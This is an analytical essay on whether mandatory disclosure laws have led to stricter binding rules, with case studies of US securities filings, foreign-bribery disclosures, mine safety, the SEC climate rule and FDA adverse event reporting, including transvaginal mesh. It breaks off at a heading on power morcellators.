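# Whether mandatory disclosure laws lead to stricter rules: the record from securities filings to frontier AI

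## How a reporting duty could lead to a binding rule

A disclosure law requires a company to report or publish information without telling it how to behave. For example, the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires chain restaurants to print calorie counts on their menus but lets them keep serving the same dishes. A substantive rule is a binding requirement or ban on conduct, such as an emission limit, a product ban or a required safety measure. One such rule is the hygiene code that sets the temperature at which restaurants must keep meat, and an inspector can order a kitchen that breaks it to comply.

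In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) trace American disclosure laws back at least to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 and the securities acts of 1933 and 1934. The same scholars counted 133 disclosure policies adopted by the federal government alone between 1996 and 2005, according to The American Prospect's review of their earlier book. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have extended disclosure laws to the companies that train the most capable AI models. Supporters of such laws often hope that the reports will lead to stricter rules, but the reports may instead prompt companies to improve voluntarily, or go unread.

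### From report to rule

Five things have to happen before a report leads to a rule. The law has to cover the event, the company has to report it accurately, and the report has to be comparable with those of other companies. Someone with power has to read the reports and have the legal authority, or the votes, to act on them. If each step had a 70% chance of going right, independently of the others, a reporting duty would produce a rule about one time in six. These figures are invented, but they show how a law can look sound at every step and still not produce a rule.

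Gaps in coverage are usually deliberate. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a comparison of eighteen disclosure policies, found that who must report is almost always contentious, and that companies that can no longer stop a disclosure law try to narrow its scope. Federal nutrition labelling, for instance, exempted fast-food outlets and full-service restaurants, where Americans spent about half of their food money. Lawmakers also set a reporting threshold, the size, quantity or severity below which a company has to report nothing. Some threshold is unavoidable, since a duty to report everything would overwhelm the agency. But a company may be able to move an activity to a place or unit where the duty does not apply, a problem known as leakage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, advises lawmakers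 to build in a way to revise thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metric itself.

The accuracy of a report depends on whether somebody checks it. A company weighs the harm an unwelcome report would do against the penalty for a false one and the odds that anyone will notice. For years, the US Department of Labor reviewed only a small percentage of the financial reports that unions had to file, and it imposed modest penalties. Fung and colleagues record that late and incomplete filings were common. Reported figures can also improve while conduct stays the same. Some factories lowered the totals they reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, the US register of toxic emissions, by changing their estimation methods.

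Companies' disclosures are hard to compare without a common measure, and no single company has much reason to create one. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, gives the example of fuel economy. If each car maker chose its own test conditions, buyers would struggle to compare the figures. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) solved this problem by imposing one test. A common measure can still be a bad one, as in San Diego, where the cutoffs for restaurant hygiene grades were so generous that 99% of restaurants received an A. Rule-makers arguably need comparable figures more than shoppers do, because to set a limit, an agency has to know what ordinary companies and the best ones already achieve.

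Someone must then be able to act on the data. Many buyers have to notice a label before it affects a manufacturer, whereas one legislative committee or agency office may be enough to start a rule. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires US banks to disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and census tract. Few borrowers consult the figures, but community groups, economists and bank regulators have used them, and Fung and colleagues credit these users with evidence that left little doubt about racial discrimination in lending. Reports fail at this step when they go to an office without the staff to analyse them, or when they arrive too late. Large US employers, for example, must give sixty days' notice of a plant closure, by which time they have long since made the decision.

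The mortgage data influenced banks because some of the people who read them already had power over the banks. Banks became sensitive to their lending record mainly when they wanted to merge, since they then had to show that they met the lending requirements of another statute, the Community Reinvestment Act. Where readers have no such power, they need new legislation, which may not pass. Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell explain in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) that the EPA's requirement that thousands of facilities disclose their greenhouse gas emissions began as preparation for a possible cap-and-trade law, under which companies would have traded a limited number of emission permits. Congress never passed the law, so the EPA had the data but not the programme that had justified collecting them. Bommasani and colleagues see a way round part of this difficulty, because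 officials may be able to act on reported AI incidents under existing powers, and a review of those powers would show where they need new ones.

### Change without a rule

Disclosure can also change what companies do even if the law on conduct stays the same. Buyers may switch to a product with better figures, and Craswell points out that they don't need to understand the figures to do so. Few drivers know how the EPA runs its fuel test, but a car maker still gains by scoring better than its rivals. He calls a disclosure "dynamic" when it improves the products on sale in this way, and "static" when it helps people choose among existing products.

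Investors are the most attentive audience, and their reactions matter to managers because a company's share price affects the cost of raising capital and often part of managers' pay. Neighbours and local campaigners rely on publicity and negotiation, as the community groups did with the banks, because they have no purchases to withhold. Litigants can cite a company's own report as evidence that it knew of a hazard, or sue because the report is false or missing.

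A firm's managers may act before any of these people do. A duty to report often makes a company measure something it had never added up. Some chief executives who had to sign their companies' toxic emission reports told researchers that the requirement made them consider the total for the first time. Weil and colleagues cite studies in which chemical companies took steps to cut pollution, and water agencies acted on contaminants, before any public response.

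Disclosure can change conduct without improving it. Hospitals that must publish death rates from heart surgery can lower those rates by turning away the sickest patients. Where companies do improve voluntarily, their progress could make a binding rule more or less likely. A company that has already improved loses little from a binding standard and may welcome one that burdens its rivals, but a legislator who sees the same progress may conclude that the problem is being solved without a rule.

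### First step or substitute

Many advocates of disclosure regard it as the first step towards regulation. Lawmakers who know too little to write a good rule can learn from the reports, which is the reasoning behind what Bommasani and colleagues call "evidence-generating policy". The reports may also lead people to organise. Weil and colleagues find that disclosure policies gain value when groups form to defend and strengthen them, and those groups may later ask for binding rules as well. The greenhouse gas register was meant to lead to a cap, but the cap never followed.

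Sceptics expect disclosure to reduce the pressure for a binding rule. When the public is angry and industry resists regulation, a legislator can vote for transparency, which almost nobody opposes, and tell voters that something has been done. Craswell defends disclosure against critics who say it almost never works, but concedes that it sometimes gives lawmakers "a convenient excuse for ducking the more difficult choices".

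Experiments on a related kind of policy offer the sceptics some support. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) report six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Support for a carbon tax fell when respondents also learned of a possible "nudge", a scheme that would put households on green energy by default. The effect appeared only when the nudge addressed the same problem as the tax. Hagmann and colleagues attribute it to false hope that the milder measure will solve the problem cheaply. Because the experiments tested a default rather than disclosure, and measured survey answers rather than legislative votes, they make the sceptics' account plausible without establishing it for reporting laws.

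Governments do not always take the steps in the order that either camp supposes. In American workplaces, safety standards came first, with a Massachusetts law of 1886. Compulsory accident insurance followed from 1902, and the federal regulator did not require employers to inform workers about hazardous chemicals until 1983. That disclosure requirement extended existing regulation to hazards it had not covered. In the 1980s, the Federal Trade Commission went straight to a ban on the worst debt collection practices. It had considered making lenders disclose the collection terms in their loan contracts, but decided that lenders would not compete on them, because a lender known for leniency would attract the borrowers most likely to default.

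If a disclosure law has produced a decade of reports but no binding rule, it may have been a first step that stalled or a successful substitute for a rule. To tell which, one has to check whether opponents of a rule cited the disclosure law in the debate as a reason to wait, and whether supporters pushed less hard once they had it.

### Judging a case

Anyone who credits a disclosure law with a stricter rule has to show what the reports revealed, whether rule-makers used it, and what would probably have happened without the law. The reports often reveal less new information than they seem to. Regulators may already have had the figures from inspections, or a newspaper may have published the information before the first report arrived.

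Documented use means a record in a statute's history, a rulemaking file or a court decision showing that rule-makers relied on the disclosed data. Some of these records are stronger evidence than others. A senator who quotes a total in a speech may have decided how to vote long before. An agency that uses the reports to work out which plants a limit should cover, or how strict to make it, has relied on them in a way that is hard to fake. The absence of a citation proves less than its presence, since people also use figures without citing them.

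The main difficulty is working out what would have happened without the law. Craswell explains that this is especially hard for disclosure laws because lawmakers rarely pass one until the public is already worried, and the worry may produce the later change by itself. The timing of a change can help show whether the law contributed. In the United States, high-fat salad dressings were slowly losing market share before Congress passed a nutrition labelling law in 1990, but the steep fall began in 1994, when the labels became compulsory.

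Cigarettes offer a better test because disclosure stopped and started. From 1950 to the early 1960s, magazines or advertisements gave each brand's tar and nicotine levels in some periods but not in others. Average levels typically fell in the periods with disclosure and stopped falling in the periods without it. Public concern about smoking grew more or less steadily throughout, so it cannot easily explain why the decline halted and resumed. Legislatures seldom switch disclosure on and off, so for most binding rules the nearest equivalent is a comparison with a place or an industry that had the same scandal but no disclosure law.

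That comparison matters because one scandal, disaster or shortage may cause both the disclosure law and the later rule. The common cause is easy to see in American fuel economy law. After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which set binding targets for each car maker's fleet and required a mileage label on new cars. Fuel economy improved, and Craswell thinks the label probably helped, but nobody would argue that the label led to the targets. If Congress had required the label in 1975 and set the targets in 1979, many people would have argued that it did, even though the embargo would have explained both just as well.

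The other problem is that people remember the famous successes. Fung and colleagues drew their main lessons about effectiveness from eight policies that other researchers had already evaluated in some depth. These were not a random sample, and they were few compared with the 133 federal policies of a single decade. Even a well-known success can look weaker when examined closely. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades in their windows, and in 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Nearly thirty jurisdictions around the world then adopted grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials and commentators had cited the result in 61% of the adoption debates they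 could identify.

Ho and colleagues also extended the hospital data from five years to twenty-six. The longer series showed that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, and that admissions in Los Angeles were already falling from a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, they found almost the same apparent effect. In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had declined relative to central and northern California, but reported that the decline was statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The outbreak explains this pattern with fewer assumptions than the alternative, that grading in Los Angeles also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the finding that inspection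 scores rose, so the grades may well have made kitchens cleaner without reducing hospital admissions.

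## Securities disclosure and the rules that followed it, 1933 to the present

### Publicity instead of approval

When Congress regulated the national sale of securities in 1933, it chose disclosure over a stricter model already used by states. Kansas had passed a law in 1911 that let a state official forbid the sale of a stock or bond if he thought its terms unfair or its prospects poor, an approach lawyers call merit review. Most other states had followed with laws of their own. An early draft of the federal bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission stop an offering by a company in unsound condition, but Congress set that draft aside. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company may offer shares in almost any venture, however poor its prospects, if it first files a detailed statement with the government and gives buyers a prospectus. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 added regular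 reports from companies whose shares trade on an exchange, and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to administer both laws.

The best-known argument for disclosure came from Louis Brandeis, a lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, whose *Other People's Money* (1914) attacked the commissions that investment banks took for selling securities. He expected disclosure to lower commissions without a legal cap, because investors who could see that a commission was excessive would refuse to pay it. "Sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants," he wrote, and advocates of disclosure have quoted the line ever since. They less often quote his warning that a filing in a government office would achieve little by itself. He wanted the facts in large type on every circular and advertisement. The prospectus instead became a long technical document, and in 1934 William O. Douglas,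 who later chaired the SEC, complained that the investors most in need of help could not understand it.

The 1934 Act also contained substantive rules, banning market manipulation and authorising limits on borrowing to buy shares. Companies had hardly begun making the new filings, so the filings cannot have led to these rules. The crash of 1929 and the Senate's hearings on Wall Street prompted both the disclosure requirements and the substantive rules.

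### Whether investors gained

The economist George Stigler published an early test of the system in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964). He compared new industrial shares issued in 1923–1928 with those issued in 1949–1955, tracking their prices relative to the market for five years. If the SEC's review had kept bad offerings away from the public, the later group should have done clearly better. But in both periods, new common stock lost about a fifth of its value relative to the market in the first year. Stigler concluded that registration had no important effect on the quality of what companies sold. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that his data contained errors and that the later issues had in fact done better. They also stressed that results varied much less in the 1950s. They credited this partly to the law, while Stigler attributed it to the exclusion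 of risky new companies. Neither side could isolate the law's effect with this comparison, because the 1920s and the 1950s differed in far more than their securities laws.

George Benston avoided that problem in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) by comparing companies at the same time. About 62% of the New York Stock Exchange companies he studied had published their sales figures before the 1934 Act, so the Act forced that disclosure only on the rest. He found no meaningful difference in how the two groups' share prices responded. But sales were only one of many items the Act covered, and it also made false figures riskier for companies that already published them. If the Act benefited both groups, comparing them would not reveal the shared benefit.

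A 1964 extension of the law gave economists a better comparison. Congress applied the reporting duties to large companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers instead of on an exchange. Exchange-listed companies had been under the same duties since 1934, so they could serve as a control group. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, looked for abnormal returns, meaning gains beyond what market movements and standard measures of risk would predict. The most affected companies had abnormal returns of about 3.5% in the weeks around the announcement that they had begun to comply. Over the much longer period from the first proposal until the law took effect, the estimate was between 11.5% and 22.1%. In an article for general readers, Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006) judged that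 the benefits, as measured by stock returns, substantially outweighed the cost of compliance.

The larger estimate is also less reliable, because it would include the effect of anything else that raised over-the-counter share prices during those months. The amendments also introduced rules on shareholder voting and insider trading, which makes it hard to isolate the value of the reports. Some of the gain may have been a transfer from insiders, who could no longer profit so easily at other shareholders' expense. Greenstone and his co-authors suggest that managers under disclosure paid closer attention to shareholders' interests. That would be a change in conduct that no rule required, although they inferred it from prices and did not observe it directly.

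### How companies came to admit foreign bribes

For forty years the filings contained almost nothing about bribery. In 1973 the Watergate Special Prosecutor, whose inquiry into President Nixon's re-election campaign had reached its donors, charged several companies and executives with making illegal political contributions from corporate funds. The SEC had no rule that mentioned such payments, but it had a general requirement that companies disclose "material" facts, those that a prudent investor ought to know before buying. In March 1974 its staff published a statement on how this requirement applied to the contributions. SEC investigators also looked at how the companies had recorded the money. The SEC (1976) reported to the Senate Banking Committee that they had found falsified accounts and secret "slush funds", some of which had also paid for bribes abroad.

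A bribe is usually tiny compared with a large company's revenue, so it was not obvious that investors needed to know about it. The SEC reasoned that even a small payment could be material if a large contract depended on it. A payment could also be material if managers had hidden it from their directors, because shareholders were entitled to judge the managers' honesty. False accounts could require disclosure whatever the size of the payment. *The Origins of the FCPA*, a history published by the law blog SEC Actions, explains that the investigations concerned corporate accountability, not the propriety of the payments. The SEC could therefore pursue foreign bribes without claiming any power to forbid them.

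By May 1976 the SEC had filed fourteen cases, and every corporate defendant had accepted a court order without admitting or denying the charges. In one case it alleged that General Tire and Rubber had kept a fund of up to $3.9 million, partly for payments to foreign officials. The SEC could not sue everyone, so it invited other companies to come forward through a "voluntary disclosure program". A company that joined had to have uninvolved people investigate the previous five years, adopt a policy against the practices, file a public account and give the enforcement staff access to the underlying documents. It received no immunity, but the SEC made clear that participation reduced the chance of a lawsuit. Companies that stayed out still had a duty to disclose material facts, so the program was only partly voluntary.

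The response surprised the SEC. Ninety-five companies had made disclosures by the spring of 1976, and more than half of them reported payments to foreign officials. In forty-six of them, at least some managers had known of the questionable activities, approved them or taken part. The SEC compared these numbers with the more than 9,000 companies that filed with it and declined to condemn American business in general, but it could not dismiss the payments as the work of a few unscrupulous people. Nineteen companies said that stopping the payments would not materially affect their business. This mattered because the main objection to a ban was that American exporters would lose contracts to foreign rivals.

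Many companies changed their conduct before Congress acted. Boards ordered the payments to stop, adopted written codes and tightened their audits. Four companies told the SEC that they would keep making certain payments, such as small sums to minor officials to settle customs claims.

The disclosures provided poor data. Companies seldom had to name the recipients, and the SEC's staff often could not tell a sales commission from a bribe passed through an agent. In May 1976 the staff of a House subcommittee found significant deficiencies in the programme and called for more detailed public disclosure. SEC chairman Roderick Hills (1976) answered the next day that the subcommittee's staff had taken too narrow a view of the programme. The vagueness hindered legislation less than one might expect, because a flat ban, unlike an emission limit, does not depend on comparable figures. A legislature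 considering a ban mainly needs to know that the practice is common and serious.

### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

The SEC asked Congress to prohibit false accounting records and lying to auditors, and to require companies to maintain internal controls over their spending, but it did not propose a ban on bribery. President Ford's administration wanted another disclosure law, under which companies would report their foreign payments to the government but face no new American ban on making them. The law-journal article *Improper Corporate Payments* records that Ford set up a task force in April 1976 under his commerce secretary, Elliot Richardson. Officials weighed a reporting threshold of $1,000 against one of $10,000, and worried that setting any threshold would imply that smaller bribes were acceptable.

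Congress chose to ban foreign bribery rather than rely on disclosure. The Senate passed a ban in 1976, but the House ran out of time, and the House Subcommittee on Consumer Protection and Finance (1977) took the matter up again the following spring. Chairman Bob Eckhardt opened the hearings by saying that about 200 American corporations, most of them among the 500 largest industrial companies, had admitted questionable foreign payments totaling more than $300 million. By September, the House committee reported that the number of companies was more than 400. The Senate committee also cited the SEC's findings as evidence of the problem. The House committee rejected the disclosure alternative partly because it would be costly, since companies would have had to report lawful commissions and promotional spending along with the bribes. According to the Justice Department's *Legislative History*,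 President Carter signed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on 19 December 1977.

The accounting provisions of the 1977 Act are stronger evidence than the totals quoted in hearings that policymakers used the disclosures. The SEC called the falsified records the "most devastating disclosure" in its investigations and proposed controls to ensure that companies spent money "in accordance with management's general or specific authorization", words that also appear in the Act. They come from an existing auditing standard, but the SEC put them in its bill because of what the companies had disclosed. The SEC, rather than Congress, prohibited false records and lying to auditors, in rules it issued in 1979.

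The ban on foreign bribes itself owes less to the programme. Senator William Proxmire had introduced a bill against such bribes before the SEC delivered its report in May 1976. By then the public had heard much about Lockheed, an aircraft maker that had paid officials in Japan, Italy and the Netherlands. A Senate subcommittee on multinational corporations had released company documents at its hearings, as Staats (1977), head of the congressional audit office, noted in *Summary of Actions Being Taken in the United States to Control Questionable Corporate Payments*. The ban did go into the 1934 Act, as a new section 30A, which was the place proposed in the House bill that SEC chairman Williams (1977) discussed in *Testimony of the Honorable Harold M. Williams*. But the final law also covered American businesses outside the SEC's jurisdiction. Two decades later, the Senate Banking Committee's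 *Senate Report 105-277* (1998) began its history of the bribery law with Watergate, then described both the SEC's discoveries and the scandals abroad.

Watergate was probably indispensable, because the disclosure laws had been in force for four decades without exposing the payments, and the SEC started looking only after a criminal prosecutor had found some of them. Lockheed alone might have been enough to produce some kind of ban. But Japan and Italy had the same scandal, and Japanese prosecutors even charged a former prime minister, yet neither country banned its own companies from bribing foreign officials until after a 1997 international convention. The comparison is imperfect, because the outrage in those countries was about the politicians who had taken the money. Still, only American legislators had hundreds of admissions from their own country's companies. The admissions made it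 hard to treat Lockheed as an exception and led to the accounting rules.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the failure of disclosure

In 2002 Congress wrote new rules because companies had made false filings. Enron, an energy trader, had used partnerships to keep debts off its balance sheet, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. The following June, the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had wrongly recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. Five weeks later President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which had passed the Senate 99–0 and the House 423–3.

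Much of the Act regulates conduct directly. It prohibits most company loans to executives, stops auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and requires audit committees made up of independent directors. It also adds disclosure duties. Executives must certify their company's reports, and managers must publish an assessment of the internal controls that the 1977 Act had made compulsory. The internal controls requirement, a conduct rule that grew out of disclosure, therefore became the subject of a new disclosure duty twenty-five years later.

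Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, attacked the conduct rules in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She argued that Congress learned from the scandals that something had gone wrong, but not which remedy would work. With an election approaching, lawmakers adopted proposals that had circulated for years. Most of the research she reviewed found no improvement from fully independent audit committees or from limits on auditors' consulting work. Executive loans had often helped managers buy shares in their own companies. She wanted Congress to make these provisions optional.

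Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that Romano had been too dismissive of the research, some of which linked independent audit committees to more reliable accounts. John Coffee, a Columbia law professor, defended crisis legislation in general in a 2012 article. He argued that investors are numerous and badly organised while the companies that oppose regulation lobby all the time, so reform can pass only when a scandal has made the public angry. Coffee may well be right about when Congress acts, but his argument does not answer Romano's complaint about the measures it chose. Congress passed the 1977 Act nearly four years after the SEC's first statement on illegal contributions, and in that time companies' own reports showed how they had hidden the money. It passed Sarbanes-Oxley less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, with much less evidence about which controls would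 have prevented the frauds.

### Moving mine-safety records into financial reports

Disclosure to investors can also make companies obey rules that already exist. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine-safety agency already published the same citation and injury data on its website, so the law gave the public almost no new information.

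Hans Christensen and colleagues used this feature in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). They compared mines whose owners had to file with the SEC to mines whose owners did not, before and after the change. Citations at the affected mines fell by 11% relative to the others and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. The loss of output suggests that the mines actually worked more carefully. Greater awareness among investors was the likely cause, judging by stock-market reactions and changes in mutual funds' holdings. Share prices have responded similarly to pollution data.

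A mine disaster could also explain the result. In April 2010, three months before the Act became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy. The comparison accounts for a general crackdown by inspectors, since that would have affected both groups of mines, but it accounts less well for pressure aimed at listed companies in particular. Even so, the study is good evidence that information on a government website can go unused until it reaches readers whom managers care about.

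### The climate rule that never took effect

In March 2024, the SEC adopted a rule that would have added climate risk to securities filings. According to *Eighth Circuit Says SEC Must Defend or Revise Climate Risk Disclosure Rule* (2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, public companies would have had to report climate-related risks that were material to their business, and some large ones would also have had to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, if material. Business groups, state attorneys general and some campaign groups sued immediately, and the SEC suspended the rule the following month while the case proceeded.

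In the 1970s the agency had stretched a general disclosure duty to cover bribes and won court orders that no corporate defendant contested. This time it wrote a detailed rule on a subject that divided the two parties, and opponents treated the disclosure requirement itself as regulation of conduct. Hester Peirce, a Republican commissioner, had objected to the 2022 proposal because it would show managers how regulators expected them to run their companies.

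After the change of administration in 2025, the SEC stopped defending its 2024 climate disclosure rule but did not repeal it, and asked the Eighth Circuit to decide the case. The court refused in September 2025, telling the agency that it was responsible for deciding whether to rescind, change or defend the rule (Bloomberg Government, *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them*, 2025). The SEC proposed rescission on 29 May 2026 (Orrick, *SEC proposes rescission of 2024 climate-related disclosure rules*, 2026). Public pension managers objected that information about companies' climate risks was valuable and not always available elsewhere (Chemnick, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*, 2026). A coalition of state financial officers welcomed the proposal, which would save companies an estimated $7.9 billion, according to West Kentucky Star's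 *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*.

The comment period closed on 3 August, and the SEC had apparently not held a final vote by early December 2026. If it rescinds the rule, investor advocates may sue in turn (Law360, *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit*). The rule never took effect, so no company filed a report under it, and it produced no data for investors or legislators. Many large companies must report their emissions anyway under a California law, SB 253. The state's reporting deadline fell only days after the SEC stopped taking comments (Duman 2026, *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives*).

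## Adverse event reports for drugs and devices, 1961 to the present

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The SEC uncovered foreign bribery, but only Congress could ban it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, can often act on its own in response to what companies report. Companies send the FDA adverse event reports, which record harm to patients after they used a drug or device, whether or not the product caused it.

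The duty to report on drugs grew out of the thalidomide disaster. The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, warned the company that mothers of babies born with missing or shortened limbs had taken the drug early in pregnancy. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany before the end of the month. In December the Australian obstetrician William McBride described the same pattern in a letter to The Lancet. The drug injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide. At the time no government systematically collected reports of such cases, so the discovery depended on a few doctors who noticed something unusual among their own patients.

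Few of the children harmed by thalidomide were American, because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to clear the drug without better evidence of its safety. Even so, the company that wanted to sell it had given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for "investigational" use. The Washington Post told Kelsey's story in July 1962, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments that October. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and wait for FDA approval before selling it. They also had to report adverse events once it was on sale.

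The thalidomide scandal produced both the reporting duty and much stricter substantive rules in the same statute, as the crash of 1929 had done for securities. The new rule on effectiveness did not address what had gone wrong, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, and the scandal revived his stalled bill.

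### Who has to report, and when

Reporting on devices came later. Congress gave FDA broad authority over devices in 1976, after a contraceptive implant called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women. According to an FDA notice, the agency first required manufacturers and importers to report problems in 1984. Two years later, congressional auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached FDA. Congress responded to this gap in 1990 by extending the reporting requirement to hospitals and similar facilities.

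*Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the current reporting duties for drugs. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* does the same for devices. The main duties are listed below.

| Who reports | What | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug manufacturer | Serious harm of a kind not on the drug's label | 15 calendar days | FDA |
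| Drug manufacturer | Other adverse events | Every quarter for three years after approval, then every year | FDA |
| Device manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 calendar days | FDA |
| Device manufacturer | Event that calls for urgent action to protect public health | 5 working days | FDA |
| Hospital or similar facility | Death that may involve a device | 10 working days | FDA and the manufacturer |
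| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury that may involve a device | 10 working days | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown |

For years the FDA kept drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and device reports in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Patients and individual doctors may also submit reports but are not required to. A drug company that files a report does not admit that its drug caused the harm, which removes one reason not to report.

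The 15-day deadline covers only harm that the label does not already mention. Once a warning is on the label, manufacturers can leave further cases of the same kind for the periodic report. The deadline is therefore designed to alert FDA to new risks, not to count how often known ones occur.

### How reports become a signal

Analysts search the databases for signals, which are combinations of a product and an event that appear more often than expected. Suppose a database holds 101,000 reports, 1,000 of them about a new drug. The counts below are invented.

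| | Liver failure | Any other event |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 40 | 960 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 |

Among reports on the new drug, the odds that the event was liver failure are 40 to 960, or about 0.042. Among reports on all other drugs they are 1,000 to 99,000, or about 0.010. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the reporting odds ratio:

(40 × 99,000) ÷ (960 × 1,000) = 4.1

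Liver failure makes up a much larger share of the new drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, which allows for chance, runs from 3.0 to 5.7. A common convention is to treat a ratio as a signal if the interval's lower end is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so this one would easily qualify.

The ratio still doesn't measure how often the drug harms patients, because the table contains only reports. Forty cases would be one in every 250 patients if 10,000 people had taken the drug, and one in every 250,000 if ten million had, but the ratio would be 4.1 either way. The ratio can also change when the amount of harm stays the same. If a newspaper story led doctors to report forty old cases, it would double to about 8.3, and a thousand extra reports of headaches would cut it to 2.0. The drug also may not have caused the cases, since doctors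 may have given it mainly to people whose livers were already failing.

The device database, MAUDE, has the same limitation. It does not record how many procedures doctors perform, so *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices that treat irregular heartbeats, could show which complications made up most of each catheter's reports but could not rank the catheters by risk. A signal gives FDA a reason to look for better evidence in trials, medical records or published studies. The agency lists the drug signals it is examining on a public page, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

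### Transvaginal mesh

Surgeons used transvaginal mesh to treat pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which the bladder, uterus or rectum bulges into the vagina. FDA regulated the mesh as a class II, or moderate-risk, device. A manufacturer could sell a new version, usually without testing it in patients, after showing that it was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market. FDA cleared more than 100 applications for prolapse mesh this way.

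In October 2008, after more than 1,000 reports about mesh for prolapse and urinary incontinence, the FDA warned doctors of complications but described them as rare. Its *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011) counted 1,503 reports on prolapse repairs between 2008 and 2010, more than five times as many as in the previous three years. The FDA said it was hard to tell why. Surgeons might have been using more mesh, the 2008 warning might have made doctors more likely to report, or more women might have been harmed.

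The same review shows that a complication rate calculated from the reports would have been far too low. Industry figures implied that about 100,000 American women had prolapse repairs with mesh in 2010. If the two previous years were similar, FDA received one report for every 200 operations. But in 110 published studies covering 11,785 women, the mesh eroded through the vaginal wall within a year in about 10% of those with transvaginal mesh, and erosion was only one of the complications. The studies also showed no clear benefit to patients over surgery without mesh. FDA now told doctors that serious complications were not rare.

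An advisory panel recommended in September 2011 that FDA move transvaginal mesh for pelvic organ prolapse into class III, its high-risk category. From January 2012, the agency ordered manufacturers to study the mesh products they were already selling, and it had issued 126 such orders to 33 companies by the time it formally proposed the change. FDA's *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2014) lists device reports as one of three sources for the decision, along with published research and the concerns of doctors and citizens, and states that continued reports had prompted the agency to reconsider the classification.

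The proposal also cites 19,043 adverse events from 2011 to 2013. That total is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the increase probably reflected litigation. Tens of thousands of women were suing the manufacturers by then, and a company must report injuries it learns of from lawsuits. FDA could not have relied on the reports alone anyway. Its regulations do not accept isolated case reports as valid scientific evidence that a device is safe or effective, although officials may use them to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable.

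The consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for a ban on the mesh in 2011, and FDA refused in 2014. FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Surgical Mesh* (2016) explains why the agency still did not ban it when it completed the reclassification. A ban required a finding of "unreasonable and substantial risk", and officials thought mesh might help some women with severe or recurrent prolapse. Reclassification let them put the burden of proof on the manufacturers, who had until July 2018 to apply for approval with clinical evidence for each product.

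Boston Scientific and Coloplast applied for approval of their mesh. In February 2019 a second panel advised that, to be approved, mesh should work better than ordinary surgery after three years and be about as safe. The companies' data did not meet that standard, and on 16 April 2019 the FDA ordered them to stop selling the mesh, ten and a half years after its first warning. When the longer studies ended in 2021 and 2022, mesh had proved about as effective and as safe as ordinary surgery. The FDA kept to its decision because mesh can erode, a risk women avoid if surgeons repair them with the women's own tissue.

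The reports led FDA to examine mesh, but published research convinced it that the harm was common, and the agency took the products off the market because the manufacturers failed to show a benefit. Australia's regulator reached much the same result in late 2017 after reviewing clinical studies. American officials might therefore have done so without the reports, though probably later, since something else would have had to prompt the 2008 warning and the review that followed.

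### Power morcellators

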